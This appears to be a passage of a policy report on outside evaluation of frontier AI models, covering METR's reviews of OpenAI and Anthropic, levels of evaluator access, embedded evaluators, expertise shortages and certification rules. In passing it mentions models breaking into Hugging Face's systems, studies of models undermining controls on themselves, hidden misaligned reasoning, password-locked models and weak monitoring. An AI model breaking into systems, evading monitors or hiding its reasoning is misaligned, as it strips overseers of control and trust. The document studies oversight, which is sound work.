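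|---|---|---|
| Could better elicitation raise the score a lot? | Larger budget and two other scaffolds | It had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
| Did training hide the model's abilities or reasoning? | Review of 81 transcripts with visible reasoning | It hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
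| Do the results fit what OpenAI knows? | Time horizon close to the trend | It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results |
| Could the model interfere with safety work at OpenAI? | Evidence that the model was generally unreliable | It didn't rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work |
| Is the 20-hour limit reasonable? | Projection from past models | It supplied confidential information |

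METR assumed that OpenAI's statements were true and did not verify them, so its conclusion depends on OpenAI being both honest and well informed.

The statement about elicitation leaves some uncertainty even if OpenAI was honest. If an internal scaffold raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 4 hours, OpenAI might reasonably not call that drastic. But if the same scaffold helped future models equally, METR's worst case would rise from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 20 hours, leaving no safety margin. OpenAI also couldn't tell METR about a technique that nobody had tried.

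The projection covered only OpenAI and assumed no major breakthrough. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had built by February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's revised tasks. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest METR was right to leave a margin above its calculated worst case.

METR also had little time. It got access to an early version of the model on November 4 and to a later version on November 7. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the later version and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. It could repeat the tests quickly because its tasks and software were ready, but the schedule left little time to design new tasks.

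Finally, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

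### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

An outside evaluator can also review a developer's argument without testing the model. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. In its first such review, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained more private evidence by asking questions. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low.

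Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

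They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer can, without contradiction, accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. If a test would give a reassuring result for 90% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones, that result multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The reviewer might still think the model is safe because it can't yet do the dangerous things reliably.

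As models become more capable, that reason weakens and elicitation becomes more important, because evaluators who underestimate a model's capabilities may also underestimate its risk.

For this review, Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

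### Levels of access and the skills they need

To compare such arrangements, it helps to separate access to the model from access to information about it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, do this and treat time as a third factor. They divide model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, depending on how much of the model's internal working evaluators can see or change. Each kind is useful only to people with the right skills:

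| Access | What evaluators can do | Skills that make it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (black-box) | Run tests and read the outputs, sometimes with the reasoning or with refusals removed | Prompting, scaffold design, reading transcripts |
| Fine-tuning and some internals (grey-box) | Train the model on their own examples, see the probability of each token, see how safety filters respond | Preparing training data, statistics |
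| Full internals (white-box) | Read and change activations, write their own training objectives, test safety filters separately | Research on model internals, machine-learning engineering |
| Documents and staff | Learn how the developer trained and tested the model, and check its internal results | Knowing what to ask and noticing gaps in the answers |

Access to token probabilities can save evaluators a lot of testing. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer that is three tokens long. With ordinary queries, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the evaluator can see that the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 in turn, they can multiply them to get 0.001. But the evaluator has to know which answer to look for, and the calculation is less simple when the model reasons or uses tools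 before answering.

The same probabilities can help someone work out the model's size and design, which developers want to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most such risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, recording what evaluators do and limiting each person's access to what the work requires.

They combine the kinds of access into three levels:

- *Access Level 1* provides queries, including versions without refusals, and basic information about the model. It might be enough for a minor update.
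- *Access Level 2* adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's own evaluations. It suits models with significantly greater capabilities.
- *Access Level 3* adds full internals, details of the training data and complete internal evaluation reports. It suits cases where the decision to release a model depends on the result.

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mainly through queries, with some access to the model's reasoning. With this access, METR could try different scaffolds but could not check the model's activations for signs that it recognized it was being tested.

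In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered Level 2 clearly achievable for the leading companies. They knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI took a step towards such testing in November, when it agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, analyse its models from the inside.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. It also recommends giving them relevant information about the system's instructions, training, known vulnerabilities and earlier test results. Where users can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to fine-tune it too. Early adopters include METR, SecureBio and Transluce.

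AEF-1 is flexible enough to suit many kinds of test, but it doesn't specify exactly when evaluators need each kind of access. A developer could decide that queries are enough when the evaluators think they need the model's weights. The taxonomy at least gives both sides terms for describing their disagreement.

### Too little time to use the access

More access doesn't help much if evaluators have no time to use it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

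Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build suitable scaffolds or repeat failed runs. This is plausible, since METR's engineers once spent two to three weeks on elicitation for each of two models. An evaluator with five days can run existing tests and try some obvious prompts, but a low score is then weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

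Longer testing may delay a release, and the developer's staff have to support the evaluators throughout. The model may also change during the test, so evaluators may end up assessing a version that nobody will use. Developers can partly solve these problems by sharing information early. If evaluators know which tools and settings worked best in the developer's own tests, they don't have to spend their first week rediscovering them.

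### Moving evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. These *embedded evaluators* would work inside the company, follow models through training and talk directly to staff, instead of testing a nearly finished product.

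Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence, because some would help criminals or competitors. Independent evaluators can examine that evidence and publish conclusions about it. Anthropic says these evaluators need to know how evaluations go wrong. They also need to be independent, which it says rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started this arrangement with a team from METR.

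OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

The details of the METR team come from Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms at length. The two arrangements differ in several ways:

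| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing commitment | Four months |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training data, records and staff |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto conclusions but can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
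| Information from staff | Included in employee-like access | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't provide employee-level access. That criticism seems fair, since a team that can see only selected records may miss a problem elsewhere. A narrow investigation could still be valuable if the team has good access to the relevant training run.

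The strongest reason for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that some problems arise before the final test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems arose much earlier in development. A test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo adds that risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its model, including whether its monitors cover every internal use, which outsiders can't establish by sending prompts.

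METR's experience also supports giving evaluators deeper access. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that its study of four companies was broad and deep enough to put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

Critics doubt that the evaluators will be independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Such ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

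METR has published critical reviews, which is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but it might have been harsher without the ties. Gyges is right about METR's authority, since it can publish a warning but can't stop Anthropic from using a model.

Even independent evaluators with full access may get the answer wrong. In the auditing game described earlier, the auditors could examine activations and train the models, but still misclassified three of the five models. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing "verifying" and "auditing" before the science is ready, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

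More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. They want companies to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise, give them access equal to that of highly privileged staff, and protect them from retaliation. They also want the evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, a condition that a large consultancy such as Accenture could find difficult to meet. They would allow redactions only for a limited time and to protect things like security, privacy and intellectual property.

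METR's reports of November 5 show how much a company could remove even under a narrow rule. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

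Anthropic let METR share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is arguably legitimate. METR was still able to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence they covered.

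Much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine it. For now, deeper access has improved METR's understanding more than the public's ability to judge whether METR is right.

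## Whether a shortage of expertise limits evaluation quality

Better access doesn't help evaluators who lack the people to use it, and many researchers think that people are what the field mainly lacks. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, start from the assumption that access to technical talent is the bottleneck for AI safety work. They don't test it. Written out for evaluations, the argument has four premises:

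1. A good evaluation needs several skills together.
2. Few people have those skills.
3. Evaluations made without them are measurably worse.
4. More people with these skills would improve evaluations more than extra access, time or money would.

The first three claims could all be true even if an evaluator's main problem were a five-day deadline rather than a shortage of expertise. The fourth claim therefore matters most to anyone deciding what to fund, but it has the least evidence behind it.

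### Does one person need every skill?

The first premise is fairly safe if it is about teams. The DNA robot task, for example, needed both a biologist and an engineer.

Esposito and Zhang make the stronger claim that only a few individual experts in each profession, the "evaluative 1%", can write the hardest test items. A distinguished surgeon who has never used a language model wouldn't qualify. They assume that the ability to evaluate models is distributed roughly log-normally, which means a few people are far better than everyone else.

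The 1% figure is an assumption, and it doesn't by itself imply a shortage. In a profession of a million people, 1% would be 10,000, probably more than evaluators could employ.

Teams also make a shortage of expertise easier to overcome. Suppose one specialist in ten has each of three skills, and having one skill makes the others no more likely. Only one in a thousand would then have all three, or about 20 people in a profession of 20,000. But about 2,000 people would have each skill, and a team needs only one person with each.

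Spreading the expertise across a team has drawbacks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect audits to combine large firms, specialist evaluators and subject experts, and warn that this may dilute accountability and that quality may vary between the partners. The team also needs someone who knows enough about every skill to notice which one is missing, and such a person may be rarer than the specialists.

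Evaluators need more skills to test products than to test models. Kalkar and colleagues add interviewing, risk analysis, explaining results to the people who rely on them, and sometimes knowledge of the community a product affects. They cite a proposal that teams testing AI for accessibility should include people with disabilities. People with disabilities are not generally in short supply, so a team that lacks them probably didn't invite any.

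### What anyone has counted

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test the most advanced AI employ only a few hundred people full-time for this work. They base the estimate on public information from around January 2026 and call the figures approximate. Schons and colleagues instead counted people at consultancies who might be able to do technical safety work but mostly don't now.

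| Group | Estimate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of specialised independent evaluators | A few hundred | Leaves out developers' own evaluators and most academics |
| METR | 21–50 | Rough, and probably out of date |
| Apollo Research | 15–20 | Rough, and probably out of date |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Doesn't show how many work on capability evaluations |
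| Machine-learning researchers at 403 consultancies | 1,121 (80% interval 252 to 3,165) | General research skill, not evaluation skill |

The first figure counts jobs, not qualified people, so a few hundred jobs could mean that few people can do the work or that few organisations have the money to hire them. The figure also leaves out most of the people who run evaluations, since academics alone have published many thousands of papers that test language models.

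The consultancy figure is uncertain. Schons and colleagues started with 3.27 million employees and used keyword filters and language models to classify their LinkedIn profiles. On profiles that people had already labelled, the method recognised 79% of the machine-learning researchers and correctly rejected 92.6% of everyone else. At that error rate, it would wrongly accept about 240,000 of the 3.27 million employees, and correctly accept fewer than 900 if the true number of researchers is 1,121. A statistical model has to correct for these errors, and its estimate depends heavily on assumptions made beforehand. When Schons and colleagues applied the same method to Anthropic, which had about 2,000 employees, it estimated that 9 were machine-learning researchers. They call this implausibly low and attribute it to assumptions that suited consultancies but not AI labs.

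Their work trial is better evidence that some untapped talent exists. They gave eight firms three days to write a method for removing knowledge from a model in stages and to fit it into an existing evaluation codebase. Three firms scored above 90%, and two did well enough for a conditional recommendation. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30–40%, but this 2025 result is weak evidence about current agents.

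The eight firms were a small sample, and they had volunteered. The task also tested engineering, not the ability to decide what to measure or to interpret a surprising failure. Even the highly competent firms preferred an outside expert, such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the goal and take charge of the research direction. This suggests good engineers may be easier to find than people who can tell them what to build. If so, hiring consultants would ease the shortage of engineers and make the shortage of people to direct them more obvious.

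*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares base salaries for senior technical roles at two public bodies. The EU AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose AI, pays $52,000 to $109,000, while the UK AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000. Base pay excludes allowances and tax differences, so the real gap may be smaller. But an employer that pays this much less than a similar institute could struggle to recruit even if qualified people were plentiful.

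None of these studies measures how many vacancies there are, how long they stay open or how many qualified people apply. Brundage and colleagues say that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise, but give no hiring figures. A reliable count of qualified evaluators would be even harder to produce because, as Kalkar and colleagues report, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Until they do, researchers can only count people by their job titles or the words on their CVs.

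Whether a few hundred people is enough depends on how much work there is. If ten developers each hosted three embedded teams of six, the size of the teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, the teams would need 180 people, who would have little time for other work. Brundage and colleagues think existing organisations couldn't immediately provide the most demanding kind of audit to every leading developer, but could probably provide lighter ones.

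A shortage could also weaken the rules. Brundage and colleagues note that the EU Code requires independent evaluations at least to the extent that developers can find qualified assessors. The fewer assessors there are, the easier it is for a developer to say that it couldn't find one.

### When evaluators and developers know each other

Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They rely on earlier research by Bogen and others, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and similar ways of thinking about AI risk. Kalkar and colleagues don't give a figure for the overlap, so it's hard to say whether it affects a tenth of evaluators or most of them.

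Evaluators and developers draw on the same people, which makes the shortage worse in two ways. When an evaluator hires from a developer, the developer's own safety testing may lose a skilled person. Rules that protect evaluators' independence also shrink the pool of candidates. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, either way. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from assessing a company if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in it. These rules are reasonable, but they would exclude some of the people who know the most about how developers train their models.

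Adding evaluators also helps less when they think alike. Suppose each evaluator has a 50% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If three evaluators think independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will notice it. If all three were trained to look in the same places, the chance may be little higher than 50%. So increasing the number of evaluators may improve results less than recruiting them from more varied backgrounds.

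### Are evaluations worse without the skills?

The largest study of evaluation quality is the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 18,574 papers that test language models. They checked what the papers disclosed and measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available.

They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, which is 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 142.0.

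In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the best model available on the day of testing. The best available models were improving by about 12.5 points a year, so this gap is roughly ten months of progress. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

The median of 10.45 points depends on a guess about test dates, which most papers don't give. Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median rises to 14.84 points if they assume it took place on the day of publication, and falls to 3.83 if they assume a year before.

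Among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. This figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, but these papers may not be typical, since 28% of medical papers gave a date compared with only 5% of coding papers. The typical paper clearly tested a model somewhat behind the best, but it is unclear whether that model was three months behind or more than ten.

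Some papers seem to be much further behind. In 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. Only 33 of these named such a model. Most of the others just wrote "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor took to mean GPT-3.5, so some may have tested something newer.

Many papers also leave out basic settings. Only 21.2% of the relevant full texts disclosed the reasoning mode. Among papers whose model could use tools, 5.6% stated whether it had access to any. Only 1.18% of the papers disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

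This is good evidence of a problem with the literature, but it can't show that the problem is a lack of skill. Imagine a doctor who publishes a paper in 2026 about a small model from 2024. There are several possible reasons:

- The doctor didn't know that much better models existed.
- The hospital had approved only that model for use with patient records.
- The research grant didn't cover the fees for a better one.
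- The doctor ran the tests in 2024, didn't report the date, and waited a long time for reviewers.

Only the first is a lack of expertise, but all of them look the same in the data. In the last case, the gap appears only because of the assumed test date. A doctor might even have chosen the small model because patients were using it. Gringras and Salahshoor discuss cost, access and publication delay as possible causes but don't estimate how much each contributes.

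The disclosure figures have a similar weakness. The audit recorded whether a paper described its prompting, not whether the prompts were good, and a researcher can leave good settings unreported or report poor ones in full. Reporting also seems to depend on more than technical skill. Coding researchers presumably know more about language models than most doctors do, yet they reported the test date far less often. Medicine's long-established reporting guidelines may explain the difference.

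Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions about AI tested weaker models. Such a pattern might be expected if outdated models were misleading researchers. The papers with negative conclusions tested models 0.29 points closer to the best available model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study's labels for positive and negative conclusions were less accurate than planned, so a modest effect could still exist.

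Benchmarks have problems even when machine-learning specialists create them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in the field. The reviewers assessed *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what its name suggests. For example, a "reasoning" test has poor construct validity if models can pass it by recalling similar questions. The reviewers found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers.

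People who publish at these conferences usually know how to run a model, so the review supports the idea that evaluation needs separate skills, including measurement, which many capable engineers probably lack. But Bean and colleagues didn't compare benchmarks made with and without measurement specialists. The designers may also have known how to design better benchmarks but taken shortcuts because conferences reward new benchmarks more than careful ones.

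The best evidence for the third premise comes from cases where experts reworked a particular test, such as the physicists' audit of benchmark questions and the new scaffold for exploiting buffer overflows. The errors they corrected were too large to come only from a shortage of time, because someone had to recognise what was wrong with the questions or the set-up. But people tend to publish striking cases like these, so the evidence shows that missing expertise can ruin an evaluation, not how often it does.

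### Would more experts help most?

Many evaluators would probably choose more time or access over more staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that time and resources may be the most significant barrier to rigorous testing. Certifying an aircraft takes months, while evaluators often have only days. Another expert can do little about these short deadlines or the problems that waste the available time. A developer may set tight limits on how fast evaluators can send queries, or update the model halfway through and make the earlier results useless. Sometimes a fault in the connection appears only after hours of testing.

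METR's experience supports this explanation. Its broader and deeper study of four companies allowed firmer conclusions than its earlier projects. Its staff's access presumably changed more than their skill. The newer study may also have taken more work, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that limited access was holding back at least one group of skilled people.

Funding may be what limits academics. Testing the best models with good tools and large token budgets is expensive, and Gringras and Salahshoor warn that grants that don't cover this may leave independent researchers with older, free models. Among public bodies, the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, but it is unclear how the EU AI Office will get the computing power it needs, according to *Regulating AI Agents*.

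Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, invited proposals on capability evaluation until April 2025, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It named inadequate benchmarks, an underdeveloped science of evaluation and limited access for outsiders as the three main challenges. It didn't list a shortage of people, although a footnote quoted the *International AI Safety Report*'s statement that outside audits need more expertise, resources and access. The omission is only weak evidence against the fourth premise, because better benchmarks need people to write them and a call for proposals describes projects more than staff.

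A shortage of expertise is also hard to separate from a shortage of money, because money buys expertise. If the EU AI Office doubled its salaries and hired ten people from the UK institute, Europe would have no more evaluators than before. Over several years, though, higher pay might attract some of the engineers now working at consultancies, so more money could eventually ease a shortage that it may not fix this year.

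More expertise may do nothing to fix developers' incentives. Developers already employ many of the most skilled people, yet *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) finds that developers' reporting is weak in areas where bad results could harm their reputation or attract regulators. One interviewee from a for-profit company said that developers hesitate to highlight risks. The study covers social impacts such as energy use, not dangerous capabilities, but a company has similar reasons to keep quiet about both.

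Brundage and colleagues describe how American regulators let Boeing certify most of the 737 MAX itself, and how managers who put the schedule first often overruled some technical experts who raised concerns. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. More engineers wouldn't necessarily have prevented the crashes, since the ones who objected already knew enough. Outside evaluators of AI face a milder version of the same pressure, because a developer that dislikes their findings can refuse to let them test its next model.

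Evaluation quality may also be limited because nobody yet knows how to do some of the work. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can apply a method perfectly even though the method can't support the conclusion. In the auditing game, for example, skilled auditors with deep access still got most of the models wrong, and a second team with the same training might well have made the same mistakes. This is partly a shortage of people too, since more researchers could develop better methods. But training hundreds of evaluators in today's methods would help much less than adding scientists who can invent new ones.

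Given these explanations, the fourth premise looks unproven as a general claim. It's most plausible for writing and checking difficult questions, where the work is almost entirely expert judgement and costs more as models improve. It's least plausible for testing a closed model before release, where the developer controls the schedule and access.

### Who controls the equipment

Skilled people may also lack control over the tests they help to design. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. For each, they asked who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models.

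In several projects, African researchers led the design but relied on other people's resources. AfroBench, for example, covered 64 African languages using expiring credits from two providers. Adan and colleagues rated these projects as partially independent at best. Only two projects, one at Sunbird AI in Uganda and one at two South African universities, achieved high independence, and both controlled their own resources as well as the design.

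Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also measured independence rather than accuracy. A team that depends on borrowed computers can still get the right answer, but it may not be able to check the next model.

The joint tests show how this can affect quality. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated material in Kiswahili. There is no record that it ran any of the models. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and built the analysis tools. The automatic marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice marking mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the marking software.

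Poverty doesn't fully explain this division of work, because Canada has no record of running models in any of the three tests either. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. They also can't show that the division of work caused the marking errors, since automatic marking might have been just as poor if Kenya had run it.

One project in the same study suggests that a shortage of expertise does matter. Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for an evaluation that researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed. The whole project ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware doesn't explain why the hospitals didn't do this work themselves. Adan and colleagues attribute it to a combined lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority to decide what to study.

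### Telling the explanations apart

An experiment could test the fourth premise directly. Researchers would give copies of a password-locked model to many teams. Some teams would be experienced evaluators and others ordinary engineers. Within each group, chance would decide who got five days and basic queries, and who got six weeks and permission to fine-tune the model. The results might show what share of the hidden performance each kind of team recovered:

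| | Five days, queries only | Six weeks, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineers | 40% | 50% |
| Experienced evaluators | 50% | 85% |

In this invented example, expertise alone adds 10 points and so do better conditions alone, but together they add 45. Asking which one is the bottleneck would make little sense, because each adds much more when combined with the other. Cost also matters to a funder. If only ordinary engineers are available, and an experienced team would cost an extra $200,000 while longer access would cost $50,000, longer access is the cheaper way to gain the first 10 points.

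Such an experiment would take a lot of time from evaluators, who are scarce. Hiring records would be easier to collect and would help show whether evaluators are short of people or money. If they offer competitive pay and still can't fill their posts for months, people are scarce. If they turn away good applicants because they can't afford them, the problem is funding. It would also be useful to know how often evaluators decline work for lack of staff, and how often their staff are ready but can't get access to a model.

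Brundage and colleagues want independent groups to publish regular reports on how much auditing capacity exists and how fast it is growing. They also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If experienced auditors often disagree, the methods are probably too immature for extra auditors to help much. Agreement would be less informative, since people with the same training can make the same mistake.

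For academic papers, a funder could randomly give some research groups free use of the best models, give others training in elicitation, and give the rest neither. If free use closed most of the gap, cost was probably the main cause. If the groups with free use still tested the models badly, the trained groups' results would show whether skill was the problem. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but they acknowledge that a change in the gap wouldn't by itself show what caused it.

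Developers' incentives are harder to study because the evidence is inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could compare the test results a developer published with those it didn't. If the unpublished tests were just as well designed but had more worrying results, a lack of expertise wouldn't explain the developer's choice of what to publish.

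## Training, certifying and automating evaluators

Several governments now want qualified people to check AI developers' safety claims. To meet that demand, the field needs to recognise good evaluators and train more of them, or else automate some of their work.

### What competence means

Kalkar and colleagues expect an experienced evaluator to design evaluations properly, apply methods correctly, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. That is a reasonable definition of competence, which people can easily confuse with other qualities they want in an evaluator.

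Suppose an evaluator with a doctorate in computer security and no financial ties to the developer has to find out whether a model can break into websites. She gives the model a multiple-choice quiz about security terms, runs it without error and reports the score accurately. Her doctorate is a credential, which is evidence of skill but not the skill itself. Her lack of financial ties makes her independent, so she has less reason to distort the result. Neither makes the quiz a valid test, however competently she runs it, because it measures knowledge of security terms rather than the ability to break into websites.

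Part of an evaluator's competence is noticing when a method is flawed, but an individual can't always do so, because the whole profession may be using it. Even a respected benchmark leaves room for doubt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another, and a careful evaluator could run either one perfectly.

Kalkar and colleagues want separate institutions to test evaluation methods. Forensic science has "scientific foundation reviews", which examine how much evidence supports a technique and under what conditions it works. American drug regulators ask for data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose. Kalkar and colleagues would also require AI evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a client's question.

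### What the rules ask for

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives the most detail. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing, and the Code lists three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method for that risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used
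- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

All of these describe a person's past. A virologist with a PhD might never have read a transcript, so it is important to require that the team as a whole have both kinds of knowledge.

The Code is stricter about what developers give the team. Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including activations where appropriate and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get the 20 business days mentioned earlier, relevant information about training data and earlier results, and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. The Code also calls for engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might lower the score, which METR would call spurious failures.

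Developers must normally bring in outside evaluators as well. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models, and proper information security. The developer can do without them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The developer then has to consider the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give that uncertainty.

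This exemption makes sense while evaluators are scarce, since the alternative might be to block a model because every qualified team is busy. But the Code doesn't cover cases where qualified evaluators exist but turn down the developer's terms. A developer that offered low pay or insisted on a veto over publication might find nobody, and a regulator would have to decide whether its search was genuine. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

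California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that take different approaches. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the California law, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Illinois law.

| | EU Code | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an outside evaluator | Signatories with the most advanced models, apart from the exemptions | Nobody | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million, every year from 2028 |
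| Competence | Expertise in the risk, and experience in evaluating models | Staff or contractors with "sufficient technical expertise" | "Demonstrated competence" |
| Payment | Not covered in the rules on qualifications | Market rates, whatever the result | Can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| What the evaluator examines | The model | The risks of an AI system or model | Whether the developer has complied with the law |

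California's law creates the official status of "independent verification organization". A state agency must publish the criteria by January 1, 2028, after consulting working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. CIO Dive reports that a companion law sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses an earlier draft of the bill, which would have had a commission write safety standards for AI systems. In the final version, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the agency will need people who can tell a good method from a bad one, and it will recruit them from the same small pool.

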